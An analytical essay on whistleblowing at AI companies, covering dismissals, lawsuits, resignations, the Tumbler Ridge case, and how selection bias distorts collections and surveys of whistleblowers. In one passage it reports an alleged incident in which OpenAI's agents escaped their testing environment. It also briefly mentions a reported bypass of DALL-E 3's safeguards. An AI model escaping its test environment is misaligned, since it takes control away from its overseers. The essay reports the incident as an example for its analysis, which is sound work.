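OpenAI had dismissed safety staff for disputed reasons before. In 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people, reportedly for leaking, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says he had sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, with the sensitive parts removed. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* treats his account with some caution. In another case, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

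Aschenbrenner's account resembles those of 2026. He too took a concern to senior people and then lost his job over something he had shared with outside researchers. This suggests that OpenAI and its safety staff often clash over contact with outsiders. It is unclear whether the company objects to the sharing or uses it as a pretext.

In an older case, the two sides dispute even whether the employee was fired. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI at Google, had written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. In late 2020, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She told her managers she objected, asked who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if they did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an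 email she had sent to a group of colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, said the paper had ignored relevant research and had come in too late for proper review. The paper was published in 2021, so outsiders can read it and judge Google's criticism, which they can't do with the concerns in most of the OpenAI cases.

Dismissals are also easy to judge too quickly. On the day the October firings became news, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI had at that point identified neither the researchers nor the information they had allegedly shared. Casar therefore had little evidence for his claim, though he may turn out to be right.

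News reports of a dismissal rarely cover colleagues who raised the same concern and stayed. Balesni wrote his proposal with others at OpenAI, and Korbak was surely not alone in wanting METR to see more. If Balesni's co-authors are still at the company and still making the argument, the subject was probably safe to raise, and something else distinguished the three researchers from their colleagues.

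### A lawsuit

Devin Kim also lost his job, but his case drew attention through a lawsuit. Kim was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and soon rose to a leading position. In June 2026, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok. He says Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

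If this is accurate, the concern got no further than one manager, even though Musk, the head of the company, wanted roughly what Kim wanted. Kim would then have needed a way around his manager, and the presentation might have provided one. But if Musk had asked for safety testing without caring much whether it happened, reaching him would have changed little. The two versions call for different reforms, and Kim's claim about Musk's wishes isn't enough to determine which is right.

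Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, so the first reports gave only Kim's side. The filing establishes only that he makes these claims. A trial could make emails and perhaps the presentation itself public, but if the parties settle, outsiders may never see either.

Lawyers write a complaint to fit the law. Kim's complaint alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, so his lawyers had good reason to describe his concerns that way, whatever words he used at work. An employee worried about something reckless but legal has a weaker case and is less likely to sue. Lawsuits therefore probably make AI employees' concerns seem to be about lawbreaking more often than they are.

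Kim was also better placed to sue than most. He filed about nine months after losing his job, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. The week before he filed, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced that he was its new president. An engineer hoping for a job at another AI company would have had more to lose. A count of lawsuits in early 2026 would have missed Kim's case, even though he had already been dismissed.

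### Resignations and open letters

A resignation usually leaves less to argue about, but the employee decides how much to explain. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including the two it fired. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on control of superhuman AI, was one of the few to give detailed reasons. He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. Leike had therefore raised his concerns internally with the people in charge, but had not persuaded them. OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. *openai exodus*, a survey of the departures, records that another person who left answered "no comment" when asked why he had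 quit.

OpenAI's exit agreements help explain such answers. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, other departing employees had to choose between promising not to disparage the company and risking their equity. Kokotajlo's equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused to make the promise but was still bound by a separate confidentiality agreement. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity back. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

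That decision allowed people to talk about events from months or years earlier. If public criticism of OpenAI rose afterwards, part of the increase would reflect the new freedom to speak and not a change in how the company treated its staff. Anyone using the number of public cases to judge whether OpenAI's internal channels were getting better or worse would need to allow for this.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.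 The letter shows that the signatories distrusted the channels they had, but it doesn't show what happened when any of them tried to use one.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Anthropic did not immediately comment, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), does not mention Coxon first raising a concern with a manager or Anthropic's leadership, though he may well have done so. As reported, his resignation is therefore evidence of what one researcher believed about the industry, but it reveals hardly anything about how Anthropic handles a concern.

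Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts and were still at the company when the Associated Press reported this two days after he resigned. So at least two people could side with a critic in public without immediately losing their jobs. But two days is a short time, and dismissing them that week would have been very bad publicity for Anthropic. We know about these two only because they replied to a colleague who had quit, and we would not know about colleagues who made the same point in a meeting.

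In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development, according to KJZZ. Wang signed what seems to be the same letter, and OpenAI dismissed her about two months later. The signatories might provide a better test because they are a large group identified before anyone knew what would happen to them. A researcher could follow them for a year or two and compare their promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues who did not sign. Signing a letter with a thousand others is safer than confronting a manager alone, so it would be alarming if the signatories fared badly, but good results wouldn't prove that internal channels work.

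### A complaint to a regulator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, went to a regulator while still working at the company. In December 2023, he found what he considered a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind one of Microsoft's products. He reported it inside Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. About two weeks later, he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he complied. He then wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board that the company's image tool produced violent and sexualised pictures even from harmless prompts.

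Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such reports, and OpenAI had already said that the technique Jones described did not get past its safety systems. But within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. The timing suggests that Microsoft acted because of the publicity rather than his internal report, although its engineers may already have been working on the problem.

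The public knows about this complaint because Jones published it. Regulators generally keep such complaints confidential, at least until they bring a case. If an employee had complained to the same agency and told nobody else, the public would not have known, even if the company had fixed everything. The share of cases that stay hidden is probably larger for complaints to regulators than for any other route.

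### Records made before anyone knew the outcome

People who describe a dispute after it has ended badly know what they need to justify, which can distort their accounts. Messages written before the dispute was resolved avoid this particular distortion, but they may still become public because of how it ended.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources said that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the authorities. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting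 suspect months ago* reported OpenAI's confirmation that it had considered contacting them but had found no credible or imminent planning, which its rules required for a referral.

The flag, the discussion and the decision are therefore not in doubt, but it is much less clear what the reviewers recommended and who decided against them. On 2 September 2026, people present at the shooting filed thirty lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and advised telling the police. The plaintiffs also allege that the department in charge of public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

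British Columbia sued later that month and blamed Altman and other leaders instead. The province based this claim on the whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a secondhand summary of press reports. The lawsuit therefore doesn't independently confirm the leak's account that the leadership overruled its staff, since both may rest on the same few people.

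By OpenAI's account, this concern was addressed, because people examined it and gave a reason for their decision. If the lawsuits are right that executives overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, someone still answered the concern, but for a bad reason. The killings don't show which account is true or prove that the threshold was wrong. Any threshold will miss some dangerous people, and a lower one would send police to the homes of many harmless people.

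Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* is more useful for judging the process because it includes cases that ended differently. It relays another Wall Street Journal report, about a summer 2025 meeting where staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to decide when to involve the police. Investigators wanted far more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for users' privacy, and the company said unannounced police visits could distress young people and their families. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but it did not report a Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his classmates with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school. As far as employees know, the teenager has not harmed anyone.

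The argument at OpenAI over whether to call the police about the Texas teenager would probably never have become public without the shooting in Canada, which a different user carried out months later. The case is unusual because its publicity depended very little on how OpenAI treated the employees who had argued for calling the police. They lost the argument and, as far as anyone has reported, went back to work, whereas the dismissals mostly show what happens to people who clash with their employer.

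After eight people had died in the shooting, OpenAI adopted much of what the investigators had wanted. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the company committed to notifying the authorities about credible threats, and that Altman apologised for not having done so in this case. OpenAI also says it would refer the same account to the police today.

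Court cases can also make older messages public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its original mission and lost before a jury in May 2026. The case revealed a September 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's research director, told Musk and Altman that a planned restructuring could give Musk absolute control over an extremely powerful AI. He also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk threatened to stop funding the organisation and left its board a few months later without gaining that control. Sutskever's concern reached the right people and the outcome he feared did not happen, although other disagreements contributed to the break.

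Sutskever's later testimony in the same case describes a more serious concern, which he raised in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. The memo accused Altman of repeatedly lying to his executives. The board dismissed Altman that November and took him back within days, after 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding his return. It's hard to say whether the channel worked, because the directors acted on the memo but then lost control of the company. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that the investigation that followed gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

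Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence about the company's mission and who controlled it, so they didn't select messages based on how an employee's concern ended. That is an advantage over a collection of dismissals. But the messages they made public come from founders and executives, who could write directly to the people in charge. A junior engineer's warning about a flaw in a test would have been of little use to either side.

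Such a warning would be very relevant to the Hugging Face incident. In the introduction to its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The introduction cites no warning from an employee. It does quote current and former staff on the danger of losing control of AI, but they were speaking about the technology in general, not reporting that this test was unsafe.

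Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them matters a great deal for judging internal channels. If it ignored them, somebody probably noticed and may have told a manager, so there may be a failed internal concern that has not yet come to light. If it missed them, employees had nothing to report, and even an excellent channel would have made no difference, though better monitoring might have. The state does not need to choose between the two explanations at this stage, and the incident should not be listed as an ignored warning until evidence of a warning appears.

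### A disagreement that led to no departure

Almost every case so far reached the public because somebody left, sued, leaked or died. A rare exception is a more ordinary disagreement over Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, one of the reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue aims its developers did not intend. According to a published review of the report, that decision was contested inside the company. The disagreement is not known to have led to a resignation, a dismissal or a lawsuit.

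Presumably some people thought the higher rating unjustified, and the more worried side won. If so, someone inside an AI company argued that a danger was greater than the official view, and the company changed its view. Such cases are largely missing from the public record. To be sure that this is one, an outsider would need to know who argued for what and whether the people who lost got a proper answer. The disagreement may also have been between senior managers, which would tell us little about whether a junior employee could have started it.

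The disagreement became public differently from the others. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports as part of its safety policy, so this report did not depend on a quarrel. A review could mention a disagreement that everyone had accepted by the following week as easily as a bitter one. In the odds formula, the chance of publicity no longer depends on whether the person who raised the concern was harmed. That dependence is the main source of bias in the dismissal cases.

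However, the company also has a say in which disagreements a reviewer can describe. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because courts, victims and former employees have also disclosed information, but it is close to the truth for disagreements that nobody leaves over. A dispute that ended with a higher risk rating makes a company look careful, so the company has more reason to let a reviewer describe it than a dispute in which staff argued for a higher rating and lost. Over several years, such reports could suggest that the cautious side usually wins, even if it usually loses.

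Outside assessors can reduce this problem only as far as their contracts allow. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI in November, has described its terms, which thezvi quotes. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. An employee's account of a manager dismissing a warning, for example, may exist only in conversation. OpenAI may also ask for confidential details to be removed, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The Hans India reports a more basic worry from Wang, that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors anything.

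Apollo did keep the right to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they can't know when a company leaves a disagreement out of its own report.

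## Collections and samples of known whistleblowers

Several groups have collected cases of whistleblowers and calculated what percentage of them, for example, first told a manager or lost their jobs. These percentages describe only the people in each collection, so their meaning depends on how those people came to be included.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that has supported AI staff with concerns since 2024. It searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It selected those about AI safety or about the companies building the most advanced AI, and has published 22 so far. Six are about named people, and 16 rest on anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. AIWI worked from public material and invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies, but it did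 not contact the companies, so only the whistleblowers had a chance to correct the accounts.

Three of the six named cases are those of Timnit Gebru, Shane Jones and Daniel Kokotajlo, whom AIWI groups with the signatories of the "right to warn" letter. In the other three, Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents, Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. These three are about technology companies in a broad sense, and give little evidence of how an AI developer handles concerns about its models.

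When AIWI announced the collection, it said that all six cases began with an attempt to use internal channels. But on its website, AIWI says that a majority did, and it labels the cases of Haugen and Kokotajlo as external only, which leaves four of the six.

Whichever number is right, visibility bias could produce it. Telling a manager is the obvious first step for most people with a concern, and those whose manager resolves it seldom end up in a collection of whistleblowers. One of AIWI's listed insights is that external reporting follows internal failure, but this would be true of the visible cases even at a company that resolved 99% of concerns. Mentioning that they tried to settle the matter privately also makes people who criticise their employer in public look fair, which gives them a reason to do so.

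AIWI's other main result is that every named case led to some change at the company. This follows largely from AIWI's definition, which counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on the company. Anyone well known enough to be in the collection has already brought scrutiny on their employer, so every case had to count as having an impact.

A stricter test would ask whether the company changed a product, a policy or its structure. AIWI's entries credit four people with something of this kind:

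- Poulson's protest contributed to Google ending the search engine project.
- Gebru's case led to changes in how Google organised its work on AI ethics.
- Microsoft updated the safety features of the image tool Jones had complained about, though it never withdrew the tool.
- Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million Teslas.

The entries for Haugen and Kokotajlo list new laws and public scrutiny. Kokotajlo's entry leaves out a good example, OpenAI's decision to release former employees from their promises not to disparage the company.

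So most of the six probably did achieve something. An employee still can't infer from this how likely they are to achieve anything, because a whistleblower whom the company, the press and the regulators all ignored would probably not be in the collection. AIWI also asks readers to share these stories with insiders who are deciding whether to speak up, and stories of whistleblowers who achieved nothing would suit that purpose less well. AIWI says it chose the cases by topic, and that may have been its only criterion. Knowing the outcomes of the nearly 50 cases it has not published would help show whether success also influenced the selection.

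### The anonymous cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes the other 16. AIWI followed 30 "selected" anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and judged that 16 concerned AI safety. In its announcement, AIWI summarises five, then states that "in each case" internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. It isn't clear whether "each case" means the five or all 16.

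Visibility bias would also produce this result, since hardly anyone would risk talking to a journalist about a concern that the company had handled well. The sources may not have tried an internal channel at all, since distrusting it would be reason enough to go to the press.

The entries contain little evidence about internal channels. The clearest evidence concerns xAI, where former employees said that safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the company's tools could be used to make sexual abuse images of children. It is unclear from most of the other entries whether anybody raised the matter inside the company. Some of the sources did not work for AI companies. A former Pentagon official was the source for a story about xAI's defence contract, and federal employees were among the sources for one about the government using xAI's chatbot to monitor its workers. These people had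 no access to xAI's internal channels, so their stories can't show whether the channels worked.

AIWI remarks that the same companies keep appearing. Seven of the 16 entries concern OpenAI and six concern xAI, slightly more than in AIWI's own summary, and none concerns Google. Like any count of public cases, this one may reflect press attention or staff who are more willing to leak as much as how the companies treat concerns.

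AIWI also found 16 anonymous cases in one year and only six named ones in almost a decade, and concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure. But the six are the case studies it has finished, with more to follow, and the 16 come from press coverage in a year when reporters were paying close attention to AI. The difference reflects how AIWI assembled the two groups more than what whistleblowers prefer.

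### A random sample of famous cases

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 facts about it. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 43% involve government bodies. Drawing at random kept the researchers from picking their favourites, but the sample still includes only whistleblowers who were well known enough to be listed.

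Employers clearly retaliated in 17 of the 30 sampled cases (57%). Missing information leaves three more uncertain, so the share could be as high as 67%. The 57–67% range leaves out sampling error, which is larger. If 17 is the right count, the share across the full lists could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had sought anonymity, while 16 of the 22 cases (73%) in AIWI's collection are anonymous. Neither figure measures how often people who report wrongdoing hide their names, because Beri and Baker started from lists of names, which rarely include people who stay anonymous, and AIWI searched for news stories with unnamed sources.

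Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to somebody outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Many of these people tried internal channels and gave up on them. However, the lists would show this shift even if it were rare among employees in general, because most cases could become famous only if a report reached somebody outside the organisation.

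Beri and Baker acknowledge most of this. They wanted reports that worked, reports that had no effect, and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but their lists supplied only the first kind. They therefore treated each case as a series of attempts, so that early reports that got nowhere could stand in for the missing failures. They also noted what they could find about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and said nothing, to make up for the lack of unreported cases.

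Both remedies help a little. An early report that failed shows how an internal channel can fail, but it comes from someone persistent enough to try again, and most people whose manager dismisses their concerns are probably less persistent. Beri and Baker did not publish the information about silent colleagues separately because it was so sparse and imprecise, though they used it to judge what had motivated the whistleblowers.

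They also defend some of their findings by citing studies that did not select for fame. The shift from internal to external reporting matches a British study of people who called an advice line. At least 87% of their whistleblowers had moral motives, which fits interviews with people who sued drug companies. At least 90% were insiders, which they call compatible with the 62% reported by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although the gap is large. They concede that fame probably explains much of why so few of their whistleblowers were anonymous.

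The study offers no such comparison for its retaliation figure, even though that figure is central to its case for stronger legal protection. The figure is therefore one of the least well supported in the study, though it is the one people are most likely to quote. This doesn't mean that it is too high for whistleblowers who go public, or that protection is unnecessary. But a reader can't apply it to an AI employee who is thinking of telling a manager about a flawed safety test.

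### Samples drawn by a later event

The studies that Beri and Baker rely on also have selection problems, because each identified whistleblowers through something that happened after they had reported.

The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It had rewarded 397 people by the time of its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2023* (2023). Over the years, the agency has said that about three-quarters of the insiders it rewarded first raised the matter inside their company or understood that their superiors already knew. The SEC's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) singles out insiders who promptly tried to get their employer to repair the harm.

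When the SEC's award programme began, companies feared that the money would tempt staff to bypass internal channels, but most of the insiders who won awards had reported internally first. This is useful evidence about that fear, but much weaker evidence that internal channels fail. In an invented example, 1,000 employees report internally and their companies deal properly with 990 of the reports. Three of the other ten employees go to the SEC and win awards, as does one person who never told the company anything. Three-quarters of the award recipients then tried an internal channel first, although such channels worked 99% of the time.

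Award recipients are also a tiny minority of those who contact the SEC. In the 2024 fiscal year, the agency received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. Awards go only to people whose information led to a successful case, which leaves out employees who were mistaken, had weak evidence, or worried about something legal. Many employees with AI safety concerns would fall into one of these groups.

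*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with people who sued drug companies. US law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of what the government recovers. With help from the Justice Department, the researchers identified 17 such cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. They found 42 whistleblowers behind these cases and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they sued.

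Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. One took his concerns to the head of his department, then to an executive vice president, and eventually to the chief executive. Companies dismissed the complaints of 12 insiders and told them to do as instructed, and told another four that the behaviour was legal. Eighteen reported that the company had pressured them for complaining, and only two still worked in the industry after the settlement. All 26 whistleblowers received money (a median of $3 million), but most thought it small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

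These accounts show in detail how companies ignore internal warnings, and the settlements make the whistleblowers more credible. But the 82% who reported pressure are not typical. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit. Some of the others came to it after hiring a lawyer for another reason, such as unfair treatment at work. Employees whose companies punished them were therefore more likely to learn about the fraud law from a lawyer and end up in the study.

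Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) analysed 868 cases from a British advice line for people with concerns about their workplace. Callers typically made two or three internal attempts before going outside, if they went outside at all, and tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. Because people can call in the middle of a dispute, the sample includes many cases that never reached the press or a court, which makes it better than the other samples for learning what people do when a first attempt fails. It still leaves out most people whose first attempt succeeded.

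Some researchers have deliberately studied people who fared badly. For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers and interviewed 58, whom they found through advocacy groups and personal contacts. They included only people who had left their role because they spoke up, whether by resigning, moving within the organisation or losing their job. Respondents' costs averaged nearly £25,000 a year. Such a sample is a sensible way to measure what losing a role costs a whistleblower, but it can't show how often speaking up leads to that loss, because everyone in it had left their role. Kenny and Fotaki note that organisations address many disclosures internally, with at least some improvement.

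In an American study by Rothschild and Miethe (1999), about two-thirds of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Retaliation was most severe when the misconduct was systematic and important to the organisation, which is worrying for AI employees whose concerns are about their company's main product. These results are easy to misread, however, because researchers can recruit only people whom somebody recognises as whistleblowers. An engineer who reported a fault to a manager and got it fixed may never have thought of herself as one.

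The share of people who first tried an internal channel differs widely between the samples that report it.

| Sample | How people got into it | Size | First tried an internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's named cases | Public case about AI or a leading AI company | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Beri and Baker | On a list of notable whistleblowers | 30 | 50% |
| SEC award recipients | Information led to a penalty | 397 by 2023 | About 75% of insiders |
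| Kesselheim and colleagues | Fraud lawsuit that the company settled | 26, including 22 insiders | 82% of insiders |

Some of the variation may be real. A fifth of Beri and Baker's cases come from intelligence agencies, where employees may see internal channels differently than a drug company's sales staff do. None of these percentages is a safe assumption for AI companies.

More samples of this kind would not show how often internal channels succeed. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) studied what happened to companies after employees accused them of financial misconduct, and they acknowledge that cases resolved internally are generally unobservable. They could compare accused companies with others, but a company that quietly corrected its accounts after an employee complained would have looked like one where nobody complained.

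### Why most retaliation cases involve internal reports

One statistic about internal reporting has already been used in advice for AI employees. It comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and three colleagues at his firm. They reviewed published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, two American laws that protect employees who report violations of securities law. In the 102 cases where the record made clear whom the employee had told, 91% of the employees had complained of retaliation for internal reports alone, 5% for reports to the government alone, and 4% for both. Illegal retaliation was found in 19 cases, of which 18 involved only internal reports and one involved both kinds.

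From this, Kohn and his colleagues conclude that employees who report internally face retaliation at a higher rate than those who go to the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (2024), the firm's announcement of the research, quotes Kohn on the "extreme risks" of internal reporting. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) repeats the figure to AI staff and warns that raising concerns internally may increase their risk.

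The conclusion treats the share of retaliation cases in which the employee had reported only internally (91%) as if it were the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. An employee deciding what to do needs the second figure, which can be far lower. If nearly everyone who reports does so internally, internal reporters will make up most retaliation cases, just as about 90% of people injured in car crashes are right-handed only because about 90% of all people are.

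There is some evidence that nearly all employees who report misconduct report it internally. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* cites a survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported the misconduct they had seen to someone outside the company. Suppose that 98 employees report internally for every two who go only to the government, a ratio of 49 to 1. In Kohn's retaliation cases, the ratio is about 18 to 1. Employees who went only to the government would then be over-represented in those cases, and their risk of retaliation would be about 2.7 times that of internal reporters. If 10% of reporters went only to the government, internal reporting would instead be about twice as risky. The risks would be equal if about 5% did.

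The 2.7 figure is unreliable because it rests on about five external cases and a secondhand survey figure covering all kinds of misconduct, and it assumes that both groups are equally likely to appear in a published decision. The data from Kohn and his colleagues don't show whether internal or external reporting is more dangerous. They suggest that employees who report anonymously to the government are safer, which may well be true, because the employer doesn't know whom to punish.

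The timing of retaliation may also inflate the share of internal reporters. An employee fired a week after telling her manager counts as an internal reporter, even if she was about to call the SEC. Most insiders who won SEC awards had first raised their concerns internally, yet only 4% of Kohn's cases involved both internal and external reports.

The 91% figure is, however, relevant to the legal reform that Kohn and his colleagues want. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects only whistleblowers who report to the SEC. If about nine in ten employees who bring retaliation cases reported only internally, the ruling removes one source of protection from most of the people who need it, even if the risk to each person who reports is small. But the figure gives an AI employee no reason to avoid reporting to her manager. To compare the risks of reporting internally and externally,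 researchers would have to find people who had done each, including those who never sued, and ask what happened to them.

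## Surveys that include people who never went public

Researchers can estimate how common different outcomes are by surveying a whole workforce, or a random sample of it, instead of starting with known whistleblowers. They ask employees whether they saw wrongdoing in a recent period, whether they reported it and to whom, what the organisation did about it, and what happened to them afterwards. Such a survey gives equal weight to an employee whose manager fixed the problem the same afternoon, one who ended up in court, and one who told nobody.

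### US federal employees, 1980 to 2010

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears civil servants' employment appeals and monitors the civil service, has run surveys of this kind for decades. In December 1980 it sent a questionnaire to about 13,000 randomly selected employees of 15 federal agencies. Miceli and Near used the replies in their 1985 study of who reports wrongdoing. The board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the results with a second survey from 1983, and its *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) covers surveys from 1992 and 2010. In the table, an identified reporter is someone others knew to be the source of the report.

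| Year | Replies (response rate) | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Observers who did not report it | Identified reporters who said they suffered reprisal or threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,592 (66%) | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| 1983 | 4,897 (65%) | 23% | 69% | 23% |
| 1992 | 13,432 (64%) | 18% | 40% | 37% |
| 2010 | about 42,000 (58%) | 11% | 35% | 36% |

In surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, people who were identified as the source of a report most often said that nothing had happened to them. In 1980, 55% said this, and about 11% said their managers had given them credit. In 2010, the figures were 44% and 7%.

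Retaliation against identified reporters seems to have become much more common over the thirty years, while the share of reporters whose identity became known fell from 76% to 43%. If reporters who stayed unidentified suffered no retaliation, the rate among all reporters was about 15% in both 1980 and 2010. Perhaps more of the employees who could hide their identity did so, leaving mainly people in exposed positions among those identified. Managers may also have become more vindictive, and the board changed some of its questions, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

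Retaliation rates also depend heavily on the denominator. About 400 people in the 2010 survey said they had suffered reprisal or threats for reporting something, which is 36% of identified reporters but about 1% of all respondents. The Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* reports that perceptions of reprisal against whistleblowers rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These percentages probably include employees who had only seen others suffer reprisal, so they can't be used to extend the last column of the table.

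Hardly anyone in these surveys went public. In 2010 a third of observers told their immediate supervisor, a fifth told a more senior one, and 5% told their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. Only 0.6% of observers told the news media, which would be roughly 30 of the 42,000 people who replied to the survey. That was too few for the board to compare their treatment with that of employees who kept their reports internal.

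### Australia and New Zealand

Whistling While They Work is a series of Australian-led research projects on how organisations treat employees who report wrongdoing. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), from the second project, presents survey answers from 17,778 people in 36 public bodies and ten businesses or non-profits. About 41% of respondents had seen wrongdoing and 28% had reported it, so roughly 70% of those who saw it reported it. Brown notes that most studies put this figure at about half, and that the sample was probably not representative because most of the participating organisations already had a strong interest in whistleblowing.

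Of the reporters, 42% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. When asked about the most serious report by somebody else that they knew of, managers and compliance staff said the reporter had fared badly in 34% of cases. The two groups were not describing the same cases, so the difference doesn't prove that either was wrong, but it is reassuring that their answers were broadly similar.

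The two groups disagreed more about whether the organisation had dealt with the problem. Among ordinary employees who had reported something, 37% said the organisation had confirmed the wrongdoing and at least partly dealt with it. Managers and compliance staff said the same of 56% of the cases they described. Some of the gap probably arises because organisations fail to tell employees what they did about a report, so an employee may think it failed even when the company fixed the problem. Half of the employees either didn't know whether anyone had investigated or believed that nobody had.

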